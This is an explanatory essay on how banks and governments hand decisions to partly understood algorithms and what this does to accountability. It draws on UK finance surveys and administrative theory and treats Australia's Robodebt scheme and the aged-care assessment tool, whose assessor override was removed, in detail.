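# Handing decisions to partly understood machines, and what it does to institutions

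## What it means to hand a decision to a machine

An institution hands a decision to a machine when a computer program's output settles a case, or settles it unless a person steps in. This is called delegation, and banks, courts, welfare agencies, hospitals and scientific fields all now practise it in some form. For example, a customer asks her bank for a loan. A clerk enters her income, debts and address, and the program returns a score of 540. The bank lends at 580 and above, so the clerk turns her down. When she asks why, he can read out the score and perhaps a stock phrase about the length of her credit history. He does not know how the program arrived at 540, which answer would have changed the score, or whether it contains a mistake, and his manager probably does not know either.

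The program behind that score could be a rule-based system, which applies rules that people wrote down, such as adding points for a steady job and subtracting them for a missed payment. Or it could be a learned model, whose behaviour comes from fitting it to data, in this case records of whether past borrowers repaid. Either way, the clerk sees the score but cannot fully explain it or say when the program will fail, so for him both are partly understood systems.

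Finance has some of the better figures on how common this is. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, collected responses from 118 firms about their use of AI. Some 46% reported only "partial understanding" of the technologies they used, while 34% claimed "complete understanding", and the shortfall came largely from models bought from outside suppliers. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) repeated the survey. According to *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important. Only 24% of firms said they understood these bought-in systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's assurances about safety. The two surveys' figures on understanding do not show a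 trend, because the 2024 figure covers all the AI a firm uses and the 2026 figure covers only what it buys in. Firms have little reason to tell their regulators that they understand less than they do, which suggests that the true position is no better.

### Four arrangements

Engineers who study automation gave up long ago on the idea that a task is either automatic or it is not. Sheridan and Verplank proposed "levels of automation" in 1978 to counter exactly that notion, as *Modeling Human–System Interaction* recounts. Their scale has ten steps, running from a computer that offers no help to one that acts and ignores the human altogether. For describing institutions, four arrangements are enough:

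- The machine informs. The program gathers and displays facts, and the clerk draws the conclusion from them.
- The machine recommends. The program proposes "decline", and nothing happens until the clerk adopts that result or chooses another.
- The machine decides unless overruled. The refusal goes out at midnight if the clerk has not stopped it.
- The machine decides alone. The refusal goes out, and no clerk sees the file beforehand.

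A machine "decides" a case if its output settles the case, whatever goes on inside the program. Delegation covers machines that decide alone and machines that decide unless a person overrules them. The second kind differs from a machine that only recommends because its output takes effect if nobody acts. If the clerk is off sick, a recommendation to refuse a customer waits on his desk, while a default refusal reaches the customer.

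That line is clear in principle but much less clear in practice. A clerk with eighty files a day, whose manager wants a written reason for every departure from the score, will accept nearly all the scores, so the bank has in effect delegated the decision. A person overrides the system by replacing its result with a different one. Human review requires more, because the person checking the result must have the information, time and power to change it. A clerk who can click "approve" but knows nothing about the customer beyond her score can override the system without being able to review its result. Even a well-placed reviewer may show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt.

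Critics complained that the ten-step scale gave designers no guidance, though it was never meant to. A single scale also doesn't show which part of the work the machine does. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore separates four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate any of these heavily while leaving the others to people. The distinction matters even when a program "only informs" a clerk, because somebody has still decided which five facts out of five hundred reach the screen.

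In the 2024 survey, 55% of AI uses involved some automated decision-making and 2% were fully autonomous. By 2026, 80% of firms had deployed AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little prompting, and 2% of firms gave those agents a high degree of autonomy. Although one 2% figure is a share of uses and the other a share of firms, both suggest that machines still rarely decide alone in British finance. The figures are less informative about systems that share decisions with people. Firms classified their own systems, and the classifications describe the formal arrangement without measuring how often the person involved changes a decision.

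### Why people cannot see how a system works

Jenna Burrell (2016), in *How the Machine "Thinks"*, traced the obscurity of such programs to three sources. The first is secrecy, as when a company hides its formula from competitors or an agency hides its criteria from people who might exploit them. The second is a lack of technical skill, since reading code is a specialised ability and people without it gain nothing from seeing the code. The third is the scale of learned models. A model may combine thousands of inputs using numerical weights set during fitting, and although every step is arithmetic, the whole calculation may not match any reason a person would give. Burrell's example is a small neural network that recognises handwritten digits. A person would divide the task into parts, such as spotting loops and horizontal bars, but the network's inner units do not correspond to those parts.

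Secrecy and lack of skill are enough to make a rule-based system opaque. Suppose the bank's program consists of forty rules that its own staff wrote in 2009, and uses no mathematics beyond addition. A competent programmer could trace the score of 540 line by line in an afternoon. But the bank withholds the rules because applicants might tailor their answers to them, the clerk cannot read the code, and the woman who wrote it has retired. To the customer and anyone at the branch who tries to help her, the program is therefore as opaque as a neural network.

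The distinction matters in practice because the remedies differ. A court can order disclosure, and an agency can train its staff or hire an expert, but neither step is enough for a large learned model. Firms turn instead to explainability methods, which estimate how a model's inputs affect its output. In the 2024 survey, 81% of the firms that used AI used at least one such method. The most popular methods measure how much each input contributed to a prediction. The clerk could learn from such a measure that the customer's credit history weighed more than her income, but not whether it should have, or whether she is the sort of unusual applicant on whom the model fails.

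Researchers disagree about how much of the opacity of learned models is unavoidable. In *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, Schmitz and Bryson (2025) object to the habit of calling AI "necessarily opaque", which they say ignores a large literature and even published standards on transparency. They also fear that the belief is self-fulfilling, because an agency convinced that no AI system can be accountable will not insist on one that keeps proper records. Their argument is strongest for the history of a decision, such as which version of the program ran, on what data and on whose authority, since a bank can record all of that for any model. It is weaker for the reasons behind a single score, where even a complete record may leave the clerk with no intelligible explanation to pass on.

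### Who decides, who answers and how the work changes

Obscurity matters to an institution mainly through its effects on three things: who really decides, who answers for errors, and how the work changes.

The bank's rules may well say that the clerk decided, but whether he did is open to doubt. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Different people often hold the two. Shareholders have limited control over their board, the top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often approve whatever the divisions propose. The main cause is unequal information. A superior can always reverse a subordinate, but one who knows little about the matter does better to approve the proposal than to risk picking something worse. Having too many responsibilities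 and too little time also makes superiors more likely to approve. Aghion and Tirole modeled human subordinates, but this part of their reasoning fits the clerk well enough. He has the right to decide, he knows less about the risk of default than the score appears to contain, and other customers are waiting.

Even if the clerk lacks real authority, the program does not necessarily have it. Somebody chose the threshold of 580, and somebody chose which past borrowers the model should learn from. In *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, Santoro (2026) argues that discretion has moved to design choices like these. Officials still review the results, but the choices that matter, about objectives, data and acceptable trade-offs, are made earlier, when the system is designed. A harmful pattern of results can therefore arise without any malfunction, and a reviewer who looks for malfunctions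 will miss it. Santoro's main illustration, an imaginary city-management platform, shows how such a shift could happen but not how often it does. On this argument, real authority over the loan might rest with the manager who set the threshold or with the supplier's engineers, or it might be divided among so many people that no one could identify its holder.

The question of who answers for a decision is about accountability, which has a precise meaning in the study of public administration. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines it as a relationship between an actor, who may be a person or an organisation, and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens treats possible consequences as essential, because without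 them the actor merely supplies information. Bad publicity can count as a consequence, and an ombudsman (an official who investigates complaints) may obtain redress without having the power to fine anyone. Transparency alone is not enough. A bank that published its whole scoring formula would be transparent, but it would not have been held to account until a particular body had examined the formula, questioned the bank and been able to bring about consequences based on its answers.

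In the loan case, the first problem is the duty to explain. An ombudsman can question the clerk, who has no explanation to give. The supplier may have one, but its contract is with the bank, not the customer. The bank owes the explanation and can bear the consequences, but part of the explanation it can give is the supplier's assurance. In the 2024 survey, 72% of firms assigned accountability for their AI uses to executive leadership, and most named three or more accountable people or bodies. Naming several may be thorough, or it may let each of them blame another. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when a harm occurs that no one could foresee or control, so that blaming any person for it would be unfair.

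The forum can have the same difficulty as the clerk. Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* that a regulator may demand transparency but be unable to assess whether a system is transparent. Authority over such systems can be, in their words, "formally asserted and practically unverifiable". A customer may then have every legal right to complain, but no body to complain to that can find the error.

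Handing decisions to a machine changes institutional practice, meaning the settled routines by which an organisation gets things done, including who looks at which file, what they write down and which skills they keep up. Parasuraman and colleagues write that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". It can also erode the skills that people need to review the machine's decisions. A clerk who once interviewed borrowers and formed an opinion of them now enters data and delivers refusals. If that goes on for long enough, the bank may employ nobody who can judge a borrower without a score, and so nobody who would notice that a score was wrong.

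### What institutions already take on trust

Long before they had computers, institutions relied on things that few of their members understood. A judge accepts the findings of a toxicologist whose chemistry she cannot check. A finance minister sets policy by an inflation figure that he could not compile. Max Weber, the German sociologist whose work is still the usual starting point on bureaucracy, considered this normal in modern administration. In the chapter of his *Economy and Society* that *The Anthropology of the State* reprints, the modern office runs on general rules, and knowledge of them is "a special technical expertise which the officials possess". The public lacks that expertise, and the person at the top largely lacks it too. Weber likened the political master who faces trained officials to a dilettante facing experts, and he noted that officials protect their advantage by keeping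 what they know secret. Two of Burrell's sources of obscurity, secrecy and unequal skill, were thus present in government offices well before anyone automated them. Aghion and Tirole took from Weber the idea that control goes to those who have the information.

Weber also described the structure around this dependence. Rules fix which office may decide what, officials keep written files, and a person who objects to a decision can appeal to a higher office. Schmitz and Bryson interpret this structure as a system for attributing responsibility among people. Officials give up some of their personal judgement and in return carry little blame as long as they follow the rules, and in a democracy the chain of responsibility ends with elected representatives. Schmitz and Bryson argue that a program can fit into this structure much as rulebooks and filing systems did. They use the term "ethics sink"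 for cases where responsibility disappears into the program, which they attribute to choices people made in designing the technology and the institution around it.

Relying on a machine does differ from relying on officials, because a program treats every case the same way. If one clerk misreads the rule on overtime pay, only his own customers suffer, and the discrepancy with other clerks' decisions may expose the mistake. A program with the same misreading applies it to every applicant at every branch. A badly drafted circular can spread an error just as widely, but officials interpret instructions as they apply them, and some will query a rule that gives absurd results. Schmitz and Bryson, drawing on the political theorist Bernardo Zacka, argue that variety of moral outlook among officials helps to keep an administration stable. They cite the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, who warns that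 widespread use of identically disposed AI systems would endanger that variety. Schmitz and Bryson reject the picture of programs as like-minded officials, but they too expect AI to reduce the variety unless an agency keeps enough staff, values their diversity and leaves them their autonomy. Errors can also spread beyond one organisation. According to 凤凰网, a faulty update from one software supplier could affect many financial firms at the same time. Uniformity also has advantages, since a program with fixed rules treats like cases alike more reliably than a hundred clerks do, and one correction fixes every later case.

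Speed makes the repetition worse. Accountability in Bovens's sense comes after the fact, so it works best when harm builds up slowly. If a clerk wrongly refuses twenty loans a week, the first complaint can succeed before the harm is large, but a program can repeat the same mistake across a year's applications overnight, before anyone has complained.

There is also nobody inside the program to question or punish. In *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, DeBardeleben (2026) starts from the fact that human operators know, before they act, that a bad decision can damage their future. When a program selects a bad action, engineers may alter it or switch it off, but it has no career to lose, and the consequences fall on the people and organisations around it. DeBardeleben accepts much of the objection that nobody punishes autopilots or medical devices either,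 and that the law rightly pursues those who make and use them. But he argues that an organisation's liability affects a particular decision only if the organisation has turned it into controls that operate beforehand, such as limits on what the program may change, and has kept the evidence for a later review. That seems right, and it means the lack of anyone to punish matters less at a bank that tests its scores and reviews its refusals, which partly replaces the missing deterrent, than at one that relies on the supplier's word.

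### Asking what machines do, and not whether they think

None of this has required a view on whether the program thinks, and many writers now deliberately leave that question out. They ask instead what a machine does or what people let it do, a substitution with famous precedents in Alan Turing and Daniel Dennett. DeBardeleben states that his argument needs no position on AI consciousness. Engin and colleagues hold that certain public decisions must keep a human answerable however capable machines become, and they leave open how capable that will be. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) classes some AI systems as a fourth "societal actor" beside people, the state and enterprises, and calls this "a functional, not ontological, claim", meaning that it concerns the systems' role and not what they are. Leaving out the question of thought does not bring agreement,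 since Schmitz and Bryson give the same kind of system no moral status of its own and count it as part of the institution's structure. Some philosophers also doubt that anyone can explain what it is to decide, or to answer for a decision, without saying something about minds, and some sociologists object that talk of handing decisions to machines hides the people who build, buy and run them. Even Schmitz and Bryson appeal in part to the human capacity for conscious suffering when they explain why officials respond to penalties, so explaining accountability can raise the question about minds again.

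## Australia: automated welfare debts and an aged-care score that assessors could not change

Between 2015 and 2019, under a scheme the public called Robodebt, the Australian government claimed at least A$1.7 billion from welfare recipients using a calculation that had no basis in law. The calculation required nothing harder than school division, so the mathematics did not make it difficult to check. In November 2025 the government introduced a more elaborate program, the Integrated Assessment Tool, which sets how much home care an older person can receive. Parliament has spent much of 2026 arguing over whether staff should be able to change its results.

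### How Robodebt produced a debt

People on Australian unemployment or student benefits report their earnings every fortnight, and the more they earned, the smaller their payment for that fortnight. The tax office records the total that each employer paid them over the year. Centrelink, the agency that pays the benefits, had long compared the two sets of records to find people who under-reported. When the records didn't match, an officer used to review the file and could ask the employer for payroll records.

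The Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, tried out the new scheme with staff in 2015 and moved it online in 2016. It worked in four steps:

1. The program compared a person's annual pay, as the tax office recorded it, with the income she had reported to Centrelink.
2. If the tax figure was higher, the department wrote to her and asked her to confirm or correct it.
3. If she did not reply, or could not supply fortnightly figures, the program spread the annual pay evenly over the period of employment that the employer had recorded, which was often the whole tax year.
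4. The program recalculated her benefit for every fortnight from that average and treated the difference as a debt.

Suppose the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar above A$100 earned in that fortnight. (The real rates were different and changed over the years.) A shop worker earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, A$26,000 in all, and claims nothing. She loses her job at New Year and claims the benefit for the 13 fortnights to the end of June. She truthfully reports no earnings and receives the A$6,500 she is entitled to.

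Her employer's record gives the whole tax year as her period of employment, so the program divides A$26,000 by 26 to get A$1,000 a fortnight. On that income her benefit would have been 500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100), or A$50. The program therefore calculates that she was overpaid A$450 in each of 13 fortnights, and she receives a demand for A$5,850. The department could add a 10% recovery fee, bringing the total to A$6,435.

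An average gives the right answer for someone whose income never varies, but the incomes of casual workers, students with summer jobs and people between jobs vary widely. These people are also the most likely to need a benefit for part of a year, so the method was least reliable for the group the department used it on.

The shop worker could escape the debt by producing payslips or bank statements, sometimes for work done five or more years earlier at a business that had since closed. Robodebt's decision therefore stood unless the debtor overturned it. The system was meant to save staff time. Officers had handled about 20,000 such cases a year, and at its peak the online system sent out about 20,000 letters a week.

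### Four years of warnings

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers in the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare law, advised that spreading annual income over fortnights did not fit the legislation. The law required assessments to use what a person had actually earned in each fortnight. Officials at first told the minister, Scott Morrison, that the plan might need a change in the law, but the proposal that went to cabinet in 2015 stated that no change was needed. In 2018 an outside law firm, Clayton Utz, reached the same view as the department's lawyers in a draft advice, which the department left as a draft.

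Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could decide welfare cases afresh, also found against the method. Terry Carney, a law professor and long-serving member, ruled in five cases in 2017 that an average could not by itself prove a debt. The department accepted those five rulings without appealing, which let it keep using the method on everyone else. The tribunal's first-level decisions were unpublished, but an appeal would have gone to a level where the reasons were made public.

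Several bodies could have held the department to account, but none did. The tribunal ruled only on individual cases. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, examined the scheme in 2017 and criticised its fairness and its letters, but did not call it unlawful. A royal commission later found that officials had misled the Ombudsman's office during the investigation. Staff also objected. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote to the head of her department in early 2017 to explain how the system was charging people who owed nothing, but her warning changed little.

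The government stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019. By then it had an opinion from the Solicitor-General, its most senior legal adviser, that the practice was unlawful, and it was about to concede a Federal Court case that one recipient, Deanna Amato, had brought.

### Findings, compensation and sanctions

When the Federal Court approved a class action settlement in 2021, it said the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million from roughly 381,000 of them. It agreed to refund that money, cancel the remaining debts and pay A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025, after the royal commission had revealed how much officials knew, the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

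Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, led the inquiry. Her *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". She found that Morrison had allowed cabinet to be misled, which he denies, and that senior officials had avoided or concealed legal advice. She heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the department pursued them for debts. Holmes put the scheme's net cost to the government at about A$565 million. It was originally forecast to save billions.

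The consequences for individuals were slower and smaller. In September 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials, including two former department heads, had broken the public service code of conduct 97 times. Only the few who still worked in the public service could face penalties such as fines and demotions. Holmes had also referred six people to the new National Anti-Corruption Commission, which decided in June 2024 not to investigate. It reversed that decision in February 2025 after its inspector criticised how it had handled a conflict of interest.

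The idea of a responsibility gap does not fit these events, because several people predicted the harm in writing and a minister or department head could have stopped it at any time. The automation increased the number of debts and removed the officer who would once have looked at the shop worker's file and noticed that she had stopped work in December.

### How the aged-care tool sets a funding level

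Australian governments have continued to automate since Robodebt. Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* groups Robodebt with other programs, including the national disability scheme, which is moving towards computer-guided budgets, and Support at Home, the aged-care program that uses the Integrated Assessment Tool. Egan (2026) reports in *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm* that the independent MP Monique Ryan asked the aged care minister, Sam Rae, in Parliament whether his reforms were "just 'robo aged care'". Robodebt and the aged-care assessment tool are less alike than that phrase implies.

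The tool grew out of a different royal commission, on aged care, which in 2021 recommended replacing several assessment processes with one. An assessor now interviews the older person, sometimes for as long as three hours, and records answers about health, mobility, memory and daily life. About 24% of assessments take place by telephone, according to evidence at a 2026 Senate hearing reported in The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. Non-clinical assessors handle home support assessments, while clinical assessors can carry out comprehensive ones, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Assessor Portal User Guide 6* (2026). The assessor may use any of 11 established clinical questionnaires, for example on depression or incontinence, and can also type free notes.

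An algorithm then turns the coded answers into a classification. It has three layers, according to *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), a set of internal papers from the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing released under freedom of information law. The first covers what the person can do, the second covers how well existing help meets the resulting needs, and the third covers "compounding factors" that make her case more complex than that of someone with similar abilities and help. The calculation does not use the free-text notes, which help the assessor write a support plan after the algorithm has set the level of funding.

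A person who qualifies for ongoing support under the program receives one of eight levels of funding, worth from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year. Public health professor Hal Swerissen gives these figures in Aged Care Insite's *New aged care algorithm under investigation by ombudsman*, and calculates that an error of one level raises or lowers a person's funding by between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year. A separate algorithm sets the person's priority, which determines how long they wait.

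*Aged care single assessment system*, from the national auditor, the ANAO, calls the tool a "rules-based algorithm". Only part of it is rules-based in the sense used here. The Aged Care Rules 2025 spell out the first two layers, but an official explained in an October 2025 email that the third consists of regression equations, which the Rules leave out. A regression equation is a weighted sum whose weights are normally fitted to data. The official thought the algorithm was "not a black box model", because independent experts could examine it, but they could do so only if somebody gave them the equations.

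The data came from a three-month trial in 2023 that gathered 22,002 assessments. Swerissen objects to how the designers used such data. He argues that researchers would ideally record what care people at each level of need went on to receive and whether it served them well, but he finds no public evidence of such a study. Instead, experts estimated how much support a given set of answers called for. An algorithm fitted to those estimates can at best reproduce the experts' opinion, including their mistakes. Swerissen adds that each of the 11 questionnaires has its own error rate, and that the errors compound when a program combines the results. His worry is fair, but errors in different questionnaires can also offset each other, and only a test of the whole tool would show its accuracy.

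### Removing the override

Assessors could override the result during early trials. Officials told the Senate hearing that a small trial in 2022, in which actors played older people, included this function. The decision to remove it was made in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget. When senators asked who had made the decision, Greg Pugh, the official in charge of home support, said it was "made by government". Dan Davies calls an arrangement in which a decision has no identifiable owner an accountability sink, and Pugh's answer comes close to describing one.

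Assessors learned of the change much later. Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that early guidance had promised them an override. The new assessment manual reached them on 31 October 2025, the day before Support at Home began. It allowed them to override the result only to recommend residential care or a short-term program, such as end-of-life care. They could not use an override to move someone from level 3 to level 4. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing prepared answers to questions it expected. One question began, "We are removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement", and the suggested reply was that assessors still used their judgement when they filled in the tool. Another asked whether assessors could override the result for First Nations people, and the answer was no. The department also planned to monitor overrides and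 raise any that broke the guidance with the assessors' employers.

The department based this on section 81-10 of the Rules, which sets out the criteria for each classification. It reads the section as allowing approval of only the ongoing level that the algorithm produces. Under the law, a human decision-maker called an assessment delegate still formally approves the classification. At the hearing, Senator David Pocock asked what this delegate was for. Julia Atkinson, an assistant secretary in the department, called the role a "check and balance", because the delegate confirms that the assessor has completed the tool properly. She said the assessor's decision "is to run the algorithm".

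By her account, the delegate signs the decision but has no right to refuse it. Even a superior who has lost real authority, in Aghion and Tirole's sense, keeps that right. A delegate who believes that a person needs level 6 must still approve level 4 if the algorithm gives level 4.

The department had hired the consultants Taylor Fry to review the data from the 2023 trial. They judged mainly whether the data could support a classification system working alongside human funding assessments, and they thought it prudent to run such systems for a period before letting them determine funding. They wrote that it was outside their scope to judge whether the system would perform well enough "to remove the role of a human decision-maker". They also found that assessors had used the depression and incontinence questionnaires with fewer than 3% of participants, probably because few people met the criteria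 for them, and had rarely used the memory tests in the first half of the trial. A large number of assessments can therefore include little evidence about the conditions that make a case unusual.

### The case for a fixed result, and the case against

The government's main argument is fairness between applicants. Pugh told senators that under the old system, Home Care Packages, people with similar clinical needs received very different help depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, 20–25% of the packages that assessors approved nationally were at the highest of four levels, but the share was as high as 60% in some jurisdictions. Pugh also pointed to A$4 billion in unspent package funds as a sign that some people had received more than they needed.

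The gap between 25% and 60% is hard to explain by need alone, which supports the claim that assessors differed, but it doesn't show which of them were right. Some regions may have older or sicker applicants, and the assessors who gave the top level most often may have been the more accurate ones. The unspent money is weaker evidence, since a person can fail to spend a package because no local provider has staff to send. Even so, there is a good case for consistency when the budget is limited, because extra money for an applicant with a generous assessor leaves less for one with a strict assessor, and the second applicant has no way of knowing this.

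The government also argues that people remain essential. Pugh said the tool "is only as strong as the information entered into it". This is true, but it limits how much the tool can improve consistency. A fixed formula weights the same answers in the same way every time, but two assessors can still give different answers about how well the same man copes with his stairs, particularly if one visits him and the other telephones.

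Critics say the formula is often wrong in ways a trained person can see. HelloCare's *Government quietly tweaks aged care algorithm rules, but the fundamental problem remains* (2026) reports that assessors resigned rather than pass on results they thought harmful, and that a 91-year-old man in Melbourne died during a ten-month wait that the algorithm had treated as acceptable. The Australian and New Zealand Society for Geriatric Medicine called the tool "unsafe". Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* reports that the industry body Ageing Australia said it had more than 150 examples of incorrect results. The best-known example became motor neurone disease, which can take away the use of a person's limbs within months. The tool repeatedly failed to register the urgency, and in June 2026 the government gave people with the disease their own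 priority pathway.

Lynda Henderson, a member of the working group that helped design the tool, said she felt "fury" at what had become of it. She said the group had intended assessors' notes and adjustments to count, but the finished system excluded them. When a reader of HelloCare's article disputed her expertise, someone replied that she had represented the Older Persons Advocacy Network in the group and had a background in psychometrics, the measurement of abilities and traits. She was one of several members, and her account does not establish whether the others also objected.

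These examples show that serious errors occur, but not how often, because people with a correct or over-generous result do not come forward. Letting assessors override the algorithm would also bring back some of the variation that the government set out to remove. Swerissen proposes treating the algorithm as a guide, letting assessors depart from it where circumstances warrant, and using the record of departures to improve it. The department would then have a running count, which it now lacks, of the cases in which a trained person thinks the formula is wrong. Officials at the Senate hearing could not say how many times delegates had challenged a result.

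### What happened to people who asked for a review

An older person who disagrees with her classification has 28 days to ask the department to reconsider it. Liao counts 989 requests in roughly the first seven months of the new system, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25 under the old one. The department had finalised 606 of the 989 by early June 2026.

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Decision affirmed | 92 |
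| Decision varied or set aside | 132 |
| Request withdrawn | 215 |
| No legal standing | 102 |
| Not accounted for in the published figures | 65 |

The department changed the decision in 22% of all finalised review requests, but in 59% of the 224 that ended in a ruling to affirm, vary or set aside the decision. At the earlier Senate hearing, officials had reported about 800 requests, of which 181 had been finalised and only 24 had led to a different decision. The 59% figure suggests that people whose requests reached a ruling often had good grounds for asking. It does not estimate the error rate across all assessments, because very few people ask for a review, and it does not separate mistakes in the answers from faults in the formula.

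That separation matters because a reviewer works under the same Rules. The reviewer can correct the record and obtain a new result if an assessor forgot to record a fall, but it is much less clear what the reviewer can do if the record is right and the formula undervalues the condition. Swerissen also notes that applicants often do not know the reasoning behind their score, so they can hardly say which part is mistaken.

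Reviews could take up to 90 days, even to correct a typing error. In June 2026 the government allowed assessors to reopen a finished assessment and correct genuine errors. If the second result differs from the first, the assessor's manager chooses the more appropriate one. This gives a human some choice over the outcome for the first time since November 2025, but only between two results of the same algorithm.

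### The Ombudsman and the Senate

The Ombudsman announced an investigation in April 2026. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) supported the investigation and called human oversight, transparency and review essential. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the Ombudsman's report of 26 October found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. It found that assessors had no legal authority to replace a result, even one they judged clinically inappropriate. It also found that public information did not adequately explain how answers led to results, and said that without more transparency the tool was a "technological black box".

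The Ombudsman also found that the department had complied with neither of two recommendations Holmes had made after Robodebt. Holmes had asked that people affected by automated decisions have a clear route to review and a plain explanation, and that agencies publish their business rules and algorithms so outside experts can examine them. She had also asked for a body to monitor and audit automated decisions.

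In its defence, the department cited the 2023 trial and more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25, which it had used to adjust the algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. Three weeks before the report, the department published information about the classification algorithm. The Ombudsman welcomed this but could not yet tell whether outside experts could use it to reproduce a result. The investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct, so a year after the launch no public body had established how accurate it was.

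The Ombudsman recommended a law that would let delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the older person's best interests. The department only "noted" this recommendation and pointed to a narrower process for escalating complex cases. The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027. An independent review of both algorithms is due to reach Parliament in the first half of 2027.

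On 2 July 2026 the Senate passed a bill to restore the override, introduced by the opposition senator Anne Ruston and co-sponsored by the Greens and Pocock. It would let qualified assessors raise a classification or priority that understated a person's needs, require decision notices to explain how the tool was used, and allow anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 to seek a fresh assessment. The governing Labor party voted against the bill and has a majority in the lower house, which must also pass it. *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (Egan, 2026) reports that Rae instead promised a new layer of human oversight designed by the government. On 18 August the Senate went further and backed a non-binding Greens motion to abolish the tool, which followed a critical television investigation, according to the Greens' *Labor humiliation* (2026). In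 late November a parliamentary committee again recommended that clinicians be able to override the algorithms, according to Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026).

The Senate's bill would let the assessor who has met the applicant change the result on the spot. Under the promised escalation route, somebody must first recognise the case as exceptional and send it up to a person who decides without having met the applicant. Fewer people will benefit from this route, and the results will stay more uniform, which is presumably why the government prefers it.

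### Where the discretion went

*Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), by the American political scientist Michael Lipsky, is the classic account of the kind of work that assessors used to do. It deals with police officers, teachers, welfare workers and others who meet the public face to face. They have more cases than they have time for, their rules are too general to settle every case, and their supervisors cannot watch them closely. They therefore ration their effort, take shortcuts and make exceptions, and these habits "effectively become the public policies they carry out". In this sense, an assessor who awarded the top level to a widow because her son had just moved away was making aged-care policy, as was a colleague in another state who would have refused it. Head office saw the results of this discretion in Pugh's range from 25% to 60%.

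Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis argued in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002) that computers were moving this discretion away from the staff at the counter. In what they call a screen-level bureaucracy, officials still handle each case, but through electronic forms that fix which facts count. In a system-level bureaucracy, the program handles ordinary cases from start to finish. System designers, legal policy staff and computer specialists then hold the discretion, because they must turn a loosely worded statute into exact conditions. Bovens and Zouridis drew on Dutch agencies that processed student grants and traffic fines, and they confined the claim to organisations that make very large numbers of similar decisions.

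The aged-care tool supports half of this. Front-line staff lost control over the level of funding, and matters they used to judge, such as how much a failing memory should add, are now fixed by the weights in the equations. But assessors still choose the answers, and they have strong reason to revisit them if they think a result is absurd. In Bovens and Zouridis's own scheme, this is a screen-level bureaucracy, in which front-line staff have discretion only over how they fill in a form.

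Their account of where discretion goes fits this case less well. Henderson helped to design the tool but had no say over its final use. Taylor Fry examined the data and left the question of a human decision-maker to others. The choice that most affected applicants, to forbid overrides, came out of a budget process, and the department then put it into practice through its reading of the Rules. So if "designers" means those who write the questions and fit the equations, the claim is wrong here. It holds only if the word also covers ministers, budget officials and lawyers. They had power over aged care before there was any algorithm, but the tool lets them exercise it over each individual case, which they could not do when thousands of assessors stood in between.

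Robodebt fits the claim poorly for another reason. Bovens and Zouridis wrote about the choices that a statute leaves open, but welfare law already based entitlements on fortnightly income. The officials behind the scheme replaced that rule with their own, which the program applied hundreds of thousands of times.

The Targeted Compliance Framework penalises job seekers who miss their obligations. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* describes how the employment department developed a change in the law but failed to carry it into its own policies and processes. Parliament had given officials discretion over whether to cancel a payment. The computer system had no step for using that discretion, so it kept cancelling payments without a decision by anyone on the front line or in head office. According to Austaxpolicy's summary, the Ombudsman found that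 the cancellations were not lawful.

### The planned law on automated decisions

Australia has no general statute on automated decisions by government. Dozens of separate Acts allow the head of an agency to have a computer program make certain decisions, and they treat the program's output as the agency head's own decision. Safeguards vary from one Act to the next. The government accepted, at least in principle, Holmes's proposal for a common framework, and the Attorney-General's Department began consulting on one in November 2024. The consultation covered safeguards such as testing a system before launch, telling people when a program has made or shaped a decision about them, giving reasons they can understand, and auditing systems in use.

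A general law could also settle what counts as a decision. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a taxpayer relied on a computer-generated letter that appeared to waive most of the interest he owed. Two of the three Federal Court judges held that the letter did not waive the interest, because no official had gone through the mental process of deciding to do so. The third judge objected that the law had to keep up with how agencies now work. On the majority's view, an agency could disown letters generated by its software unless a statute provided otherwise.

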